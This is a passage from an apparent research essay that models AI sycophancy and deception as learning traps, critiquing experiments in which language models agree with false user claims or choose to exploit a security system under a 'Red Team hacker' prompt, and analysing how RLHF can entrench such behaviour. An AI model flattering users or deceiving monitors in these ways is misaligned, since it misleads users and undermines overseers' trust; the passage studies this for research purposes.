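A wrong model might also disappear because agents that use it do worse than others. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, analyse a large population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. They ask whether the old behaviour survives when a small group adopts a larger model class, which they call a *mutation*.

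Every self-confirming equilibrium can survive every mutation, because the mutants' larger class of models can't explain the existing data any better. In a population of sycophantic assistants, the mutants would see only reactions to sycophantic answers. They could consider the possibility that honesty wins 80 per cent approval, but they could also reject it without contradicting the data, so they could all keep agreeing with users.

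This result means only that the trap can last. If some of the mutants guessed that honesty was better and tried it, they would win more approval and their numbers would grow. Once honest answers made up more than a quarter of the shared data, even the assistants with the old model would switch, because the share of sycophantic answers would have fallen below their 75 per cent threshold.

Whether a mutation displaces the overconfident deceivers depends on its size. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that uniformly strict equilibria, in which the agent prefers its action under all its best-fitting models, resist *local* mutations, which add only models close to the existing ones. If the highest possible risk rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the mutants' models fit the data better, but the mutants still expect a payoff of 78 from deception. They therefore keep deceiving and have no advantage over the others.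 A mutation that removes the upper limit lets the mutants learn that the risk is 0.7. They become honest and take over, because their payoff is 10 while the others' is −40.

Competition on payoffs can therefore give different results from comparison of fit. Ba's agent would eventually adopt the limit of 0.11, because it fits better, and would keep deceiving. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's population, a better-fitting model spreads only if it leads to actions with higher payoffs. It can lead to actions with lower payoffs, because agents that drop one false assumption but keep others may overcorrect. The old equilibrium then survives even though its model fits the data less well.

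In a study by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, cited by Fudenberg and Lanzani, people faced with evidence they couldn't explain made small adjustments to their models but did not usually arrive at the correct one. The participants also used the effects of one action to predict those of another, as the sycophantic assistant does. If AI systems revised their models in the same way, the overconfident deceiver would be more likely to move its limit slightly than to remove it. These results can't establish whether AI systems do this, so it would need to be tested.

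### Evidence the agent has no reason to look at

Even strong evidence has no effect if the agent ignores it. Ba discusses a theory by the economists Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, as do Fudenberg and Lanzani, in which agents pay attention only to what their current model treats as relevant. Such an agent may switch to a model that contains the truth, but only if the data it attends to are hard to explain with its current model. The theory assumes that actions do not affect the data, so applying it here is an extrapolation.

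As Ba describes the theory, "relevant" means relevant to the agent's decision. The overconfident deceiver would deceive at any risk of detection between 0 and 0.1, so no estimate in its range would change its choice, and it has no reason to count how often it is detected. After five attempts the data would favour the true model by 175 to 1, but the agent would never do the calculation. Such selective attention could keep the agent in the trap that Ba's switching rule removes.

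If relevance instead means relevance to payoffs, as in Fudenberg and Lanzani's description, the agent would attend to detections, because each one gives it a payoff 200 lower than a success. It could then notice that failures are far too frequent for its beliefs to be right, and the trap might disappear.

The sycophantic assistant that always agrees would notice nothing under either description, because its data fit its model. An assistant that sometimes answers honestly could collect evidence that its model is wrong and still not notice. In the earlier example of 90 sycophantic answers and 10 honest ones, 56 observations counted for agreement and 44 for honesty. Under its model, the assistant needs only that balance to choose an answer, so it can discard the record of which answers won approval. But only that record would show that 8 of its 10 honest answers had succeeded.

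### Becoming cautious without a better model

An agent may suspect that all its models are wrong and have no alternative to offer. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that responds with caution. For each of its models, it imagines that the true probabilities might be somewhat worse than the model implies, and judges an action by how well it would do in that case. The value of an action under a model $q$ is

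$$\min_{p}\left[\,\text{average payoff under }p+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right],$$

and the agent averages these values using its belief. The divergence acts as a penalty on imagined probabilities $p$ that are far from the model. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent simply trusts its models. As $\lambda$ grows, it considers worse and worse possibilities.

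The important step is that $\lambda$ depends on experience. It falls if the agent's models explain the data well and rises if they do not. Lanzani finds that the long-run result depends on how strictly the agent judges its models:

- A *lenient* agent puts too much unexplained evidence down to chance. If its models are wrong, its actions converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.
- A *demanding* agent overreacts to failures. It ends up choosing the action with the best worst case.
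- A *statistically sophisticated* agent judges its models by a likelihood ratio. It keeps a moderate level of concern, and its behaviour may settle or go in cycles.

We can apply this to the overconfident deceiver, which believes that the risk is 0.1. It values honesty at 10 whatever $\lambda$ is, because every model gives the same certain result. For deception, the minimum works out as

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-100\lambda}+0.1\,e^{100\lambda}\right).$$

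This is 80 if $\lambda$ is close to zero and falls below 10 once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.019. The agent then becomes honest, even though it still can't believe in a risk above 0.1. It doesn't need to know what is wrong with its models, only that they keep failing and that honesty is a safe alternative.

The lenient agent would go on deceiving. The demanding agent would become honest, because the worst result of deception is −100. The sophisticated agent would not deceive permanently either. One of the two properties that define its behaviour is that it does not fall short of the payoff it could guarantee itself, which here is 10, while permanent deception loses 40 per attempt. (The other is that it suffers no long-run regret if its models are correct.)

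It might still return to deception occasionally. Its models explain the results of honesty perfectly, so while it is honest, its concern that the models are wrong can fade until deception looks worth the risk again. Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank follows a conservative policy whose results it understands, grows more confident in its models, tries a more aggressive policy, and returns to the conservative one when the results surprise it.

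People seem to act with some distrust of their own models. Lanzani cites research by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky on complicated income taxes, in which about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that matched a simple linear rule, but 20 per cent fewer acted on that rule. Growing concern that their model is misspecified would produce such a gap, but so might other reasons for not acting on their beliefs.

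Caution does not help the sycophantic assistant. Its best-fitting model explains its data perfectly, so its concern fades. Even if something kept its concern high, it would still agree with users. Both of its answers lead to approval or disapproval, and neither is safe in the way that honesty is in the deception model. If $q$ is the chance of approval under the assistant's model, the cautious value of an answer is

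$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1-q+q\,e^{-\lambda}\right),$$

which increases with $q$ for every positive $\lambda$. The assistant believes that $q$ is 60 per cent for agreement and 40 per cent for honesty, so agreement looks better at every level of concern.

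## Do language models behave as the theory predicts?

The calculations so far describe an idealised learner. Xu and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether language models behave like one. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B.

Xu and colleagues tested how already trained models adapt to recent feedback, without training them further. Before each choice, they gave the model a text listing its recent choices and their results. Researchers call learning from such a text *in-context learning*, because the text is in the model's *context window*, the material it can draw on when it answers. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Xu and colleagues treat the listed history as the model's belief, citing theoretical work in which in-context learning amounts to implicit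 Bayesian inference.

### Agreeing or correcting for a score

In the first experiment, a simulated user says something false, such as "I think the earth is flat, right?", and the model chooses AGREE or CORRECT. It then receives a satisfaction score of 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is $p_S$ if it agreed and $p_H$ if it corrected the user. The *system prompt* (the model's standing instructions) tells the model to maximise this score and to look at the history to see what earns it.

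Xu and colleagues tested 100 pairs of approval rates, using ten values for each of the two rates. For each pair, every model did ten runs of 50 choices and saw only its ten most recent interactions. They kept the randomness of the models' output low, and report similar behaviour at a higher setting. They measured how often the model agreed in the last ten choices of each run, and how often it switched answers from one choice to the next (the *flip rate*).

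The results broadly match the four regions of the theory. Where $p_H$ was above 50 per cent and $p_S$ below it, all six models had a median sycophancy rate near zero, with little variation. Where the reverse held, the models agreed with the user almost every time. Where both rates were high, the sycophancy rate varied widely, which Xu and colleagues attribute to two competing steady states. Where both were low, the models flipped most often, which Xu and colleagues take as confirmation of the predicted cycle.

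Xu and colleagues present these results only as charts, with heatmaps for Qwen2.5-72B and box plots for all six models. The amount of data behind the charts is also unclear. On their project page, they claim over 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions, but the design they describe gives 6,000 runs for the first experiment and 1,980 for the second, or about 400,000 interactions in total. The claim would fit if they repeated the whole first experiment for about five different questions, but they don't say how many questions they used.

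In February 2026 the paper's public record listed only the original version, which Xu and colleagues submitted on 27 January. Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique.

### Would a simpler player do the same?

A player that knows nothing about its users could produce part of this pattern. Suppose it repeats its answer after approval and switches after disapproval, a strategy known as *win-stay, lose-shift*. It switches 80 per cent of the time if both answers win approval 20 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of the time if both win approval 80 per cent.

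When the two rates differ, the player's switches away from agreement must balance its switches back to it in the long run. Its share of sycophantic answers is therefore

$$\frac{1-p_H}{2-p_S-p_H},$$

and its flip rate is

$$\frac{2(1-p_S)(1-p_H)}{2-p_S-p_H}.$$

The table compares this player with the misspecified assistant from the theory, which puts both answers on a single scale. To match the experiment, the assistant follows the majority of its last ten observations and tosses a coin if they are split evenly.

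| Approval rates | Repeat-or-switch player: flips | Repeat-or-switch player: agrees | Single-scale assistant: flips | Single-scale assistant: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | 80% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Both 80% | 20% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| Agreement 20%, honesty 80% | 32% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Agreement 80%, honesty 20% | 32% | 80% | 2% | 98% |

Frequent flipping when both rates are low is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since both players do it. The exact flip rate would help distinguish the players, but Xu and colleagues show flip rates only in charts.

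The results where honesty is clearly better are more informative. In those cases, the repeat-or-switch player would still agree about a fifth of the time, because it switches back to agreeing whenever honesty meets disapproval. The models almost never agreed, so they were probably using more than the last result.

That doesn't mean they had the wrong model class. A third player that estimates the two approval rates separately could behave the same way. It starts each estimate at 50 per cent, as if it had already seen one approval and one disapproval of each answer, and always gives the answer with the higher estimate. If its last ten answers were all sycophantic and users approved of $n$ of them, its estimate for agreement is $(n+1)/12$. This is above 50 per cent if $n$ is more than five, which is exactly when the single-scale assistant would keep agreeing.

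This third player has a correct model class, yet it too stays with one answer if both rates are high and keeps switching if both are low. The boundary at 50 per cent comes from its initial guess about the answer it hasn't tried. Xu and colleagues conclude that their results rule out standard equilibrium models. But they compare their results with a player that already knows both approval rates, so the results don't count against a player that still has to learn them.

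The wide spread of sycophancy rates where both approval rates are high may have an explanation other than luck. Each box plot combines many pairs of approval rates. Even an agent that knew both rates would always agree with users in the half of this region where $p_S$ is higher and always correct them in the half where $p_H$ is higher, so its sycophancy rates would range from 0 to 100 per cent without any luck. Showing that luck matters would require comparing runs with the same pair of rates. The design provides ten such runs per pair, but the box plots don't separate them.

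Xu and colleagues also write that training has left language models with a "misspecified prior" that conflates satisfaction with agreement. The experiment doesn't measure this. If a language model starts with a biased belief that users like agreement, evidence can correct it. The claim that its model class is misspecified is stronger, because it means the language model cannot represent the possibility that users might like both answers.

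### Testing for a single scale

Researchers could separate the three players by writing the history themselves and asking a language model for its next choice.

| Last ten interactions | Repeat-or-switch | Single scale | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agreements: nine approvals, then a disapproval | Correct the user | Agree | Agree |
| Eight agreements with six approvals, two corrections with two approvals, ending in an approved agreement | Agree | Agree | Correct the user |

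In the second history, the single-scale assistant counts six observations for agreement and four for honesty. The player with separate estimates puts agreement at 70 per cent and honesty at 75. That difference is small, so a longer history would make a better test, such as the earlier record of 90 sycophantic answers with 54 approvals and 10 honest answers with 8.

A more direct method is to ask the model to estimate how often honesty wins approval. After ten approved agreements, a single-scale assistant that began with every value of $\theta$ equally likely would estimate 8 per cent, while the player with separate estimates would still estimate 50 per cent. A real model may start from a different estimate, so the test should measure how far its estimate for honesty falls as approvals of agreement accumulate. If it doesn't fall, the explanation of sycophancy in *Epistemic Traps* doesn't apply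 to that model, whatever its flip rate.

### A steady state or a long streak?

In theory a steady state lasts indefinitely, but Xu and colleagues looked at only the last ten choices of each run. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of switching at every choice, whatever has happened before. It never settles, and its streaks last 20 choices on average. Yet about 63 per cent of its runs ($0.95^9$) would show no switch in the last ten choices, and so would appear to have reached a steady state.

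A longer run wouldn't solve the problem if the model still had only ten interactions in memory. A steady state lasts because evidence accumulates, and so short a memory prevents that, so even the misspecified assistant can't lock in permanently.

A better test would keep the whole history in the context window. Researchers could set the approval rates at 60 per cent for agreement and 80 per cent for honesty, start half the runs with ten approved agreements and the other half with ten approved corrections, and let the models choose freely. According to the theory, a single-scale assistant that starts with ten approved agreements has a 1.7 per cent chance of ever losing that lead. A model with a constant 5 per cent chance of switching at each choice would almost certainly switch within 100 choices. So if the two groups of runs kept behaving differently for several hundred choices, that would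 be good evidence for two steady states.

Researchers would still need to find out why the sycophantic runs stayed sycophantic. They could replace one answer in ten with a correction, whatever the model had chosen, and show the model the user's reaction. The single-scale assistant would typically go on agreeing, because its threshold share is 75 per cent. A player with separate estimates would learn that honesty does better and switch. If the model switched, the problem was that it had tried honesty too few times. If it didn't, it was misreading or ignoring the evidence, and its stated expectations could help show which.

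Such a test would need more than ten runs per condition. If half of all runs end in sycophancy, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten runs and under 4 with 200.

### How models choose between two options

Bandit experiments give some idea of what to expect. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to choose between two planets in search of gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 choices, and the prompt listed the results of earlier trips.

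When both planets gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, the models rarely switched planets. At the least random output setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. In at least 90 per cent of runs, the model chose the same planet 80 or more times out of 100.

None of the simple players behaves like this. The repeat-or-switch player would flip 75 per cent of the time. An assistant that put the planets on a single scale and remembered everything would flip about 42 per cent of the time. A player with separate estimates would also try the other planet after a few failures, unless it expected that planet to be just as bad.

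The language models almost always chose Planet X to begin with, which the prompt named first. X sometimes gave a reward, and early rewards reinforced this choice. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices and found that the language models learned slowly but nearly always took whichever option currently looked better. This combination makes a small initial preference last.

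The sycophancy experiment may have a similar bias, because its prompt names AGREE before CORRECT. If the models favour the first option and then stick to it, they could appear locked into sycophancy for reasons unrelated to users or honesty. Rerunning the experiment with the order reversed, or with neutral labels in place of the two words, would test this.

It isn't obvious why Xu and colleagues' models flipped most when both rewards were rare, while those in the other study hardly flipped at all. The tasks differ in that Xu and colleagues told their models to look for what gets rewarded, showed them only ten interactions and included approval rates much lower than 25 per cent. They also report which region had the highest flip rates but not how high they were, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

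In another version of the planets experiment, X gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent. At the least random setting, the models chose X between 95 and 98 per cent of the time. They did well partly because the planet they tended to try first was also the better one.

A harder case is when the favoured option stops being the better one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests this with Centaur, a language model that researchers had trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. One option paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20, and the rates swapped after 50 choices. On average Centaur moved only weakly away from the old favourite, and in some runs it didn't move at all. This shows that a model can keep repeating a choice long after it has become the worse option. The result alone doesn't show that Centaur's updating is faulty, because a Bayesian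 learner that assumed fixed rates would also be slow to respond.

### Do models update like Bayesian learners?

The evidence for the Bayesian reading is stronger when a model only learns from data and doesn't choose which data to collect. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed language models sequences of biased coin flips. The models often started with a biased expectation but then updated broadly according to Bayes' rule. Most of their errors came from that starting expectation rather than from how they updated.

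*BayesBench* (2026) reports more mixed results. It showed models 100 flips of coins whose chance of heads was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50 per cent, and larger models were often overconfident, predicting close to 0 or 100 per cent when Bayes' rule gave a much more moderate figure.

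Such errors in the size of an estimate may not matter much for the sycophancy model, because an estimate of 95 per cent leads to the same choice as one of 60 per cent. Whether the language model acts on its estimate at all matters more.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied learning and acting separately. One of four buttons lit up red 90 per cent of the time, and the others half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the odd one out. Only this answer counted, so they lost nothing by experimenting. In some rounds one or more buttons were unavailable.

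The best possible strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the odd one, and it succeeds 67.8 per cent of the time. People and the best language models both succeeded about 61 per cent of the time. To find out where players went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how well each would have done with perfect reasoning about the evidence it had collected. The gap between that result and the optimum shows how much a player lost by collecting poor evidence, and the rest of its shortfall came from drawing the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

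| Player | Lost through poor evidence | Lost through wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Language models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, cut the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3. Without it, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Several of the weaker models gave too much weight to early evidence, forgot it too quickly, or kept pressing the same button.

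In simple tasks, models with extended reasoning come fairly close to meeting the limit theorem's assumption that beliefs fit the data. There is less support for its assumption that actions are optimal given those beliefs, because even these models often failed to press the button their evidence favoured. Xu and colleagues report how much randomness they allowed in the output but not how much reasoning, so it is hard to say which of these patterns their models should resemble.

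### Telling a model what to believe

The second experiment uses the earlier gamble on detection, with the same payoffs and therefore the same 45 per cent threshold. The model chooses between EXPLOIT, a deceptive attempt to get around a security system, and REPORT, the honest option.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 risks, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They ran each of the six models ten times at each risk under each of three system prompts. Each run had 50 choices and again used a ten-interaction history. The deception rate is the share of exploits among the last 20 choices.

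The three prompts correspond to the overconfident, conflicted and pessimistic agents in the theory. With the overconfident prompt, all six models exploited nearly 100 per cent of the time, even when the system caught almost every attempt. With the pessimistic prompt, the models hardly ever exploited, even at zero risk. The conflicted prompt produced intermediate rates, which declined as the risk rose but often stayed above zero beyond the 45 per cent threshold. These results, too, appear only as charts.

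In the overconfident result, the models were following instructions when they ignored their failures. The prompt cast the model as a "Red Team hacker" who puts the risk below 10 per cent and seldom revises this belief, "even after failures". Models shown a record of ten detections in a row went on exploiting, although such a run would be a one in ten billion event if the risk were 10 per cent.

The pessimistic prompt also goes beyond beliefs. It described the model as a cautious security researcher whose highest priority was safety, which would be a reason to avoid exploits regardless of the risk. The experiment can't separate the effect of this goal from that of the stated belief.

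The experiment also does not show that a language model has a restricted model class of its own. Gupta and colleagues found that evidence in a language model's context outweighed explicit instructions about how biased a coin was. If this also holds for risks of detection, a model that had only been told that the risk was below 10 per cent might raise its estimate after enough failures. Repeating the experiment without the hacker role and the instruction about updating would show how much of the result depends on them.

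Under the conflicted prompt, the models had to estimate the risk from how often they had been caught, raising any estimate below 10 per cent to 10 and lowering any above 60 per cent to 60. Xu and colleagues contrast the models' intermediate deception rates with the sharp change at 45 per cent that they would expect from a rational learner. A learner that remembers only ten interactions wouldn't show a sharp change either, because it stops exploiting for only ten rounds after being caught, like the short-memory conflicted agent described earlier. If it tries again whenever it remembers no exploits, it will exploit once every 11 rounds, or 9 per cent of the time, even when detection is certain. When the true risk is only 20 per cent, one early failure will still stop it for ten rounds. The instructions and the short memory therefore produce intermediate rates on both sides of the threshold.

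Changing the payoffs would better test whether a model reasons from its stated belief. Researchers could tell it that the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent and raise the penalty from 100 to 2,000. An exploit would then lose 5 on average at a risk of 5 per cent and 110 at a risk of 10 per cent, while reporting would still earn 10. A model that acted on its belief would therefore report, whereas one that was only playing the role of the hacker would probably continue to exploit.

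## Can training on human feedback produce such traps?

Those experiments tested finished models, but developers mostly shape behaviour during training, by adjusting the weights. Xu and colleagues say their model of sycophancy also describes training, so it matters whether training works like the learner in their theory.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text, train it to imitate good responses, and then use *reinforcement learning*. In this last stage, the model responds to prompts, reward signals rate its responses, and each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the ratings come from people, or from a *reward model* that predicts people's ratings, researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

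The assistant in the theory estimates how much approval each answer would get and picks the answer with the higher estimate. RLHF instead changes the probability of each answer directly, according to the reward. A language model may come to represent something like expectations about its raters, but the updates don't depend on those expectations.

### Updates that follow the higher approval rate

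The basic method is the *policy gradient*. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users with probability $\pi(S)$ and corrects them with probability $\pi(H)$, and let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds $\pi(S)/\pi(H)$. After each answer, the method changes $z$ by a small step size, times the reward, times the rate at which the log-probability of that answer grows with $z$. This rate is $\pi(H)$ for a sycophantic answer and $-\pi(S)$ for an honest one. If approval earns a reward of 1 and disapproval earns 0, the average change is proportional to

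$$\pi(S)\,p_S\,\pi(H)-\pi(H)\,p_H\,\pi(S)=\pi(S)\,\pi(H)\,(p_S-p_H).$$

Its sign depends only on which answer gets more approval. There is no boundary at 50 per cent and no threshold share.

The earlier record of 90 sycophantic answers (54 approved) and 10 honest ones (8 approved) kept the single-scale assistant sycophantic. Under the policy gradient, each approved sycophantic answer raises $z$ by 0.1 steps and each approved honest answer lowers it by 0.9. Together, the approved answers raise $z$ by 5.4 steps and lower it by 7.2, so the model becomes more honest. An approved honest answer moves $z$ nine times as far because honest answers are one-ninth as common, and this exactly offsets their rarity.

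Training of this kind therefore leads to the same behaviour as the correctly specified learner, which is the main objection to applying the theory to RLHF. But such training can also make behaviour worse. If sycophantic answers win approval 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent, the single-scale assistant could stay honest by luck, but the policy gradient would make it sycophantic.

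It may take a long time, though, because the factor $\pi(S)\pi(H)$ is small when one answer is rare, so a very sycophantic model changes slowly at first. Under the average update, a model that starts at 99 per cent sycophancy takes about 8 times as long to reach an even split as one that starts at 90 per cent, and a model that starts at 99.9 per cent takes about 76 times as long. Developers who stopped training early could mistake this slow stretch for a steady state.

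### A penalty that preserves part of the start

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the new model doesn't lose other abilities in pursuit of reward. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, training then maximises

$$\pi(S)\,p_S+\pi(H)\,p_H-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to the other must leave this quantity unchanged. That gives

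$$\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi(H)}=\frac{\pi_0(S)}{\pi_0(H)}\;e^{(p_S-p_H)/\beta}.$$

So the final odds are the starting odds times a factor that depends on the feedback. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same rule for any number of possible responses.

Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 90 per cent of the time, the approval rates are again 60 per cent for agreement and 80 per cent for honesty, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The starting odds of agreement are 9 to 1 and the factor is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Multiplying them gives final odds of 1.22 to 1, so the model still agrees with mistaken users 55 per cent of the time, even though those users prefer honesty.

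| Sycophancy at the start | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 55% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 93% | 64% | 0.4% |

A model can therefore stay sycophantic under feedback that favours honesty without being in a trap. The penalty produces this compromise, and a weaker penalty gives less sycophancy. So does repeating the training. If developers train again with the same feedback, using the 55 per cent model as the new starting point, sycophancy falls to 14 per cent, and to 2 per cent after a third round. Further rounds would not have this effect on a model in a trap.

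The result depends on the starting policy, but each starting policy leads to only one result. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that only one policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty. According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty also makes the objective strongly concave in the policy. The objective therefore has a single peak, with no lower peaks where training could get stuck.

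Both statements are about the policy, meaning the probabilities of the answers. Training adjusts a network's weights, and the objective may be much less regular as a function of those weights. The network may also be unable to produce the ideal policy. For that case, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty will push a model towards a few acceptable outputs that it can produce, and away from the ideal, varied mixture. This prediction is qualitative and concerns lost variety. It doesn't prove that the less rewarded answer can win, but it does mean that real training may not reach the single optimum on which the argument relies.

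### Committing too early

The calculation so far uses the average update, but a real model learns from the answers it happens to give. Bad luck could reduce an answer's probability so quickly that the model never gives it again.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The experiment used the *natural* policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, and subtracted a fixed number, called a *baseline*, from every reward. A baseline changes individual updates but not their average. With a baseline of −1, even the action with no reward counts as a gain of 1, so choosing it makes it more likely. Over 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

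In such a system, the initial probability of choosing the better action matters a great deal. With a baseline of −1 and a step size of 1, about 41 per cent of runs that begin with even odds never try the better action. If its initial probability is 10 per cent, the figure is 85 per cent. This is a trap in the strict sense, but it comes from a lack of trials rather than a mistaken belief about how the actions work.

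Whether this can happen depends on how quickly the probability of the better action falls during an unlucky streak. Under the natural gradient, each choice of the worse action cuts the odds of the better one by at least a constant factor. The chances of returning to the better action then add up to a finite total, so the streak can last forever. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the chance of trying the better action after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, so the agent keeps returning to the better action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows more generally that an algorithm certain to find the best action must not commit too quickly to any worse one. The natural gradient with sampled rewards violates this condition.

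Chung and colleagues found that baselines could also prevent the problem. In their two-action example, any baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better action, because a reward of 0 then counts as a loss. They also tried three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with only a 0.6 per cent probability of choosing the best one. Some runs with the noise-minimising baseline settled on the second-best action, but all 15 plotted runs found the best action when the baseline was the average reward under the current policy.

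Common methods for training language models are closer to this safer version. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. But the group may contain no honest answer. If a model is honest 1 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 answers ($0.99^{16}$) contain only sycophantic ones. In the model with two answers, the updates from such a group cancel exactly. In a real language model, the 16 answers would differ in wording, so training would keep refining the most popular ways to agree.

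A model that is honest only 1 per cent of the time learns honesty more slowly, but it can still learn it. Over 10,000 groups it gives about 1,600 honest answers, and with 80 per cent approval, those answers push it towards honesty. If it were honest only once in a million answers, there would be an 85 per cent chance that none of the 160,000 answers was honest. In that case, sycophancy would survive whatever users thought of honesty. A penalty wouldn't help such a model either, because it keeps the model close to its starting odds.

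Training can also make once-common answers rare. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied language models trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. They define a strategy as a group of answers that updates tend to reinforce or suppress together, and argue that GRPO and two related algorithms eventually concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for diverging from the starting model. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternatives.

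*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such concentration to the goal of maximising average reward, which a penalty can counteract but not remove. This agrees with the two-answer model, in which the policy gradient eventually makes the policy choose the answer with higher approval almost every time, even if the difference in approval is small.

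This work makes it plausible that training leaves a model with few alternative behaviours, but it doesn't show that the worse behaviour wins. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of penalties, the strategy with the highest reward takes over. A trap could still arise if early feedback favoured agreement for so long that the model almost never gave honest answers for later feedback to reward.

### A reward model that learns from its own effects

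Asking people to rate every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model on a sample of ratings and use it to rate the rest. The reward model has to generalise from limited data and can be misspecified in the theory's sense, even though the language model's updates require no beliefs.

This goes beyond Xu and colleagues' proposal, because they treat the reward model as part of the environment the AI system learns about. If the reward model stays fixed, the argument from a single optimum applies to whatever it rewards. But developers may retrain it on ratings of the language model's latest answers. The policy then affects the data, which affect the reward, which affects the policy. Machine-learning researchers call predictions *performative* when acting on them changes the data that later train or test the predictor.

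Suppose the reward model puts agreement and honesty on a single scale, as the assistant in the theory did. If a share $\alpha$ of the rated answers are sycophantic, and raters approve of 60 per cent of sycophantic answers and 80 per cent of honest ones, the model's best-fitting estimate is $\theta^*=0.2+0.4\alpha$. It gives sycophantic answers a reward of $\theta^*$ and honest ones $1-\theta^*$, a difference of $0.8\alpha-0.6$. The model therefore favours agreement if more than 75 per cent of the rated answers are sycophantic, the same threshold as before.

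The next table shows two language models over three rounds of training. In each round, developers fit the reward model to plenty of ratings of the latest version, then train that version against the reward model with $\beta=0.1$.

| Round | Sycophancy, first model | Sycophancy, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 97% | 61% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% |

Both columns have the same users, who prefer honesty. If the reward model had estimated the two approval rates separately, the first language model's sycophancy would have fallen from 90 per cent to 55, then 14, then 2.

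A fixed penalty does not remove the trap. Suppose every round penalises departures from the original model, which agreed 90 per cent of the time. Each round then has only one optimum, but the sequence of rounds has two steady states. Sycophancy settles at 98 per cent if the first ratings are of the original model's answers, and at 3 per cent if they are of a mostly honest model's answers.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, use a similar technique for agents whose actions also change the situation they face next. Rewarding randomness in the agent's choices makes its best policy unique for any given model of its environment. But as the calculation above shows, there can still be more than one steady state when the agent learns that model from the data its policy produces.

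The trap in this example, like the assistant's, depends on users rating answers one at a time. Reward models for RLHF more often learn from comparisons of two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that only comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one can change the learned reward for one kind of answer relative to the other. If raters compare enough of these mixed pairs, a reward model that scores only two answers will rank them correctly, however many pairs of sycophantic answers are also in the training data. When 1 per cent of answers are honest, about 2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs are mixed.

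When there are more than two answers, comparisons can also produce a misleading reward model. The standard *Bradley–Terry* model gives each answer a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers in which raters prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this circle. Across the mixed pairs, raters favour agreement on average (measured in log-odds), yet the best-fitting scores favour correction. Swapping the labels gives the worrying case, where raters favour correction but the reward model favours agreement.

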